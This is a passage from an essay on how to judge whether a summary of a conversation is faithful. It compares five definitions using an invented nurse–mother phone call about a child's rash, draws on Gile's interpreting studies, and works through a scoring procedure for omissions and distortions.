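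By that rule, the summary can leave out "useless", but it should include any complaint she made about the cream, because she apologized only for the insult. The case is different if she instead phones the next day to have the remark removed, because she meant it when she said it. The clinic could add a note that she has since withdrawn it. If the reader is investigating how the mother and the doctor get on, even the remark she regretted at once may be relevant, together with the apology.

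Sperber and colleagues also ask whether people would want a machine to correct speakers' slips silently, or only with a notice on the screen. The same doubt applies to softening, because a doctor who doesn't know the software tones things down can't allow for it.

### Fidelity to a stated brief

> A summary is faithful if it follows the instructions in a stated brief and serves the reader and purpose named there.

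In translation studies, this idea is associated with Hans Vermeer's skopos theory, named after a Greek word for "aim". Gile (1999) explains in *Variability in the perception of fidelity in simultaneous interpretation* that the theory puts a translation's purpose above how closely its content matches the source. In the 2019 article, Gile adds that professional translators owe loyalty first to the client.

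A written brief also makes someone accountable for choosing what the summary includes. If a summary leaves out the fever because the clinic asked only for the school question, anyone can read the brief and object to it.

The obvious danger is a bad brief. Suppose the old cream came from the clinic, and the clinic tells its summarizer to include only points that reflect well on the clinic. The result might be:

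> The mother asked for advice about her son's rash. The nurse told her to use a new cream twice a day for no more than 10 days, and promised to ask the doctor about school.

Every claim in the summary is true, and the summary does what the brief asks. But it omits that the mother blamed the clinic's cream for a child's asthma, so a safety officer who searches the clinic's summaries for reported side effects will conclude that she didn't report any. She may be wrong about the cream, but the officer's job is to look into such reports.

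Following the brief doesn't make this summary faithful for a reader who doesn't know about the brief. If the summary began with "Favorable points only", the officer would no longer draw a false conclusion from what it leaves out, but would still need a different summary to get the missing report. Gile notes that translators can refuse a brief that is strongly objectionable on legal or moral grounds, though such cases seem to be rare. A developer can't count on a model to refuse, but can make the software print the brief above every summary.

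### Readers with opposed purposes

Suppose the mother uses the new cream for a month, the boy's skin gets worse, and she complains to the clinic. Her adviser and the clinic's insurer both read the summary. The adviser hopes to find that the nurse set no limit, and the insurer hopes to find that she did. Both need to know what the nurse said on the call about a limit, and reader equivalence requires that both can learn this from the summary.

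The main conflict is over what to leave out. The insurer may want the summary to mention that the mother first gave a wrong account of how she was using the old cream, while her adviser would prefer to omit it. Gile describes the same pressure in negotiations, where a listener or the chair may want the interpreter to skip passages that the speaker wants everyone to hear.

Gile calls the interpreter's usual position "rotating side-taking", which means representing whoever is speaking at the moment. A summarizer can do something similar by reporting the nurse's instruction and the mother's doubts as each woman meant them. The list of critical questions should then include both sides' questions. If that makes the summary too long, both sides should get the transcript, as they probably should in any serious dispute.

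### A reader nobody foresaw

Three years later, a specialist treating the sister's asthma opens the boy's record to find out which cream the mother blamed. If the summary was written only to get an answer about school, it may not mention the cream.

The original doctor knew what the summary was for and would not have drawn any conclusion from the omission. The specialist doesn't know its purpose and may conclude that the mother never mentioned the asthma. The same summary can therefore be faithful for the doctor and misleading for the specialist. Gile gives an example from interpreting, in which foreign television stations pick up a politician's statement to a national audience and have it interpreted for viewers the politician didn't have in mind.

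A clinic can't list the questions of unknown readers, but it can put the date, the intended reader and the purpose at the top of each summary, and keep the transcript. Support also helps because it doesn't depend on the reader, so a claim that followed from the call when the doctor read it still follows three years later.

### The same examples under all five definitions

The table applies each definition to five summaries for the doctor. Apart from the feature described, each summary is accurate and complete, and the speakers read it carefully. The brief is to give whatever the doctor needs to answer the question about school, except in the fourth row, where it is to give favorable points.

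| Summary | Support | Support plus coverage | Reader equivalence | Speaker acceptance | Stated brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The nurse raised no objection" replaces her promise | Faithful | Not | Not | Not | Not |
| The asthma theory and the new cream appear side by side, which suggests a cause | Faithful | Faithful | Not | Not | Faithful |
| "10 weeks", which the doctor reads as 10 days | Not | Not | Faithful | Not | Faithful |
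| Favorable points only, without a label | Faithful | Not | Not | Not | Faithful |
| No errors, but the mother now denies the asthma theory | Faithful | Faithful | Faithful | Not | Faithful |

A sensible definition should reject the first four summaries and accept the last. None of the five definitions does this alone, but support and reader equivalence do when combined. This is only modest evidence for combining them, because the examples were invented to expose particular weaknesses.

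### A scoring procedure

The combined definition is that a summary is faithful, for a stated reader and purpose, if every claim in it follows from the conversation and it meets the conditions for reader equivalence. The brief supplies the reader and purpose, and the speakers can help with ambiguous remarks. Few summaries will meet this standard completely, so an evaluator also needs a way to measure how far one falls short:

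1. **Fix the reader and purpose.** Write them down in one sentence.
2. **List the critical questions.** These are the questions whose answers would change what the reader concludes or does. Answer each one from the whole conversation before looking at the summary. "Nobody settled this" is a possible answer.
3. **Label the departures.** Check each claim in the summary against the conversation. Then put the transcript away and answer the critical questions from the summary alone. Label each mismatch as an omission, an addition or a distortion, and count it once even if both checks reveal it.
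4. **Weigh them.** A departure is major if it would probably change what the reader concludes or does about something important, and minor if it would only cost some precision or useful background. Omissions that don't affect a critical question count for nothing. Add the major departures to one fifth of the minor ones, and reject any summary with an error that could cause grave harm, whatever its score.

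The one-fifth weight comes from Ding's study of machine interpreting, and it may not suit summaries.

The instructions are this detailed because evaluators disagree widely without such guidance. In the 1999 study, Gile had 96 people, including professional interpreters, students and teachers, judge the same three minutes of interpreting. They reported anywhere from 0 to 33 errors and omissions. Their overall ratings did not closely match those counts. Three of the four raters who reported no errors or omissions gave the interpretation only 4 out of 5, while someone who reported 12 gave it 5.

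Professional interpreters who read a transcript of the interpretation also reported more errors and omissions (6.9 on average) than those who listened to it (2.9). Gile suggests that more explicit criteria would probably reduce the variation. Even so, two people should score each summary separately, using the same kind of material, and record where they differ.

### One summary, scored for two readers

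Here is another invented summary of the call:

> The mother called about a rash that her son has had for three or four days. He may be allergic to penicillin. She has stopped using the old cream only on his face. The nurse told her to use a new cream twice a day and raised no objection to school.

Every claim in the summary follows from the call, so its support score is 100%. The first reader is the doctor, who has to answer the question about school and will keep the summary in the boy's record.

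| Critical question | Answer from the call | Answer from the summary | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long has he had the rash? | Three days, maybe four | Three or four days | None |
| Is he allergic to penicillin? | His mother thinks so, but he was never tested | Possibly | Minor omission |
| Where is she still using the old cream? | Not on his face, but elsewhere | The same | None |
| Does she distrust any treatment? | She blames the old cream for his sister's asthma | No answer | Minor omission |
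| What did the nurse advise? | A new cream twice a day for no more than 10 days | A new cream twice a day | Minor omission |
| Is the mother waiting for an answer about school? | Yes, the nurse promised to ask the doctor | Apparently not | Major distortion |

The doctor's score is 1 + 3 ÷ 5 = 1.6, where lower is better. How much the omitted asthma theory should count is debatable. If the doctor thinks the mother might refuse the new cream because of that theory, the omission becomes major and the score rises to 2 + 2 ÷ 5 = 2.4.

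The second reader is the mother, who wants a reminder of what to do. Her critical questions are how to use the new cream, when to call back, and whether her son can go to school. The summary omits the 10-day limit and the advice about fever, and it implies that he can go to school when nobody has decided that. All three departures are major, so the summary's score for her is 3. The missing details about the allergy and the asthma don't count in her copy because she supplied them herself.

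The smallest repair is to replace "raised no objection to school" with "will ask the doctor about school", which adds one word. This lowers the doctor's score from 1.6 to 0.6 and the mother's from 3 to 2. The mother's score is still 2 because her copy lacks the 10-day limit and the instruction to call back if her son has a fever.
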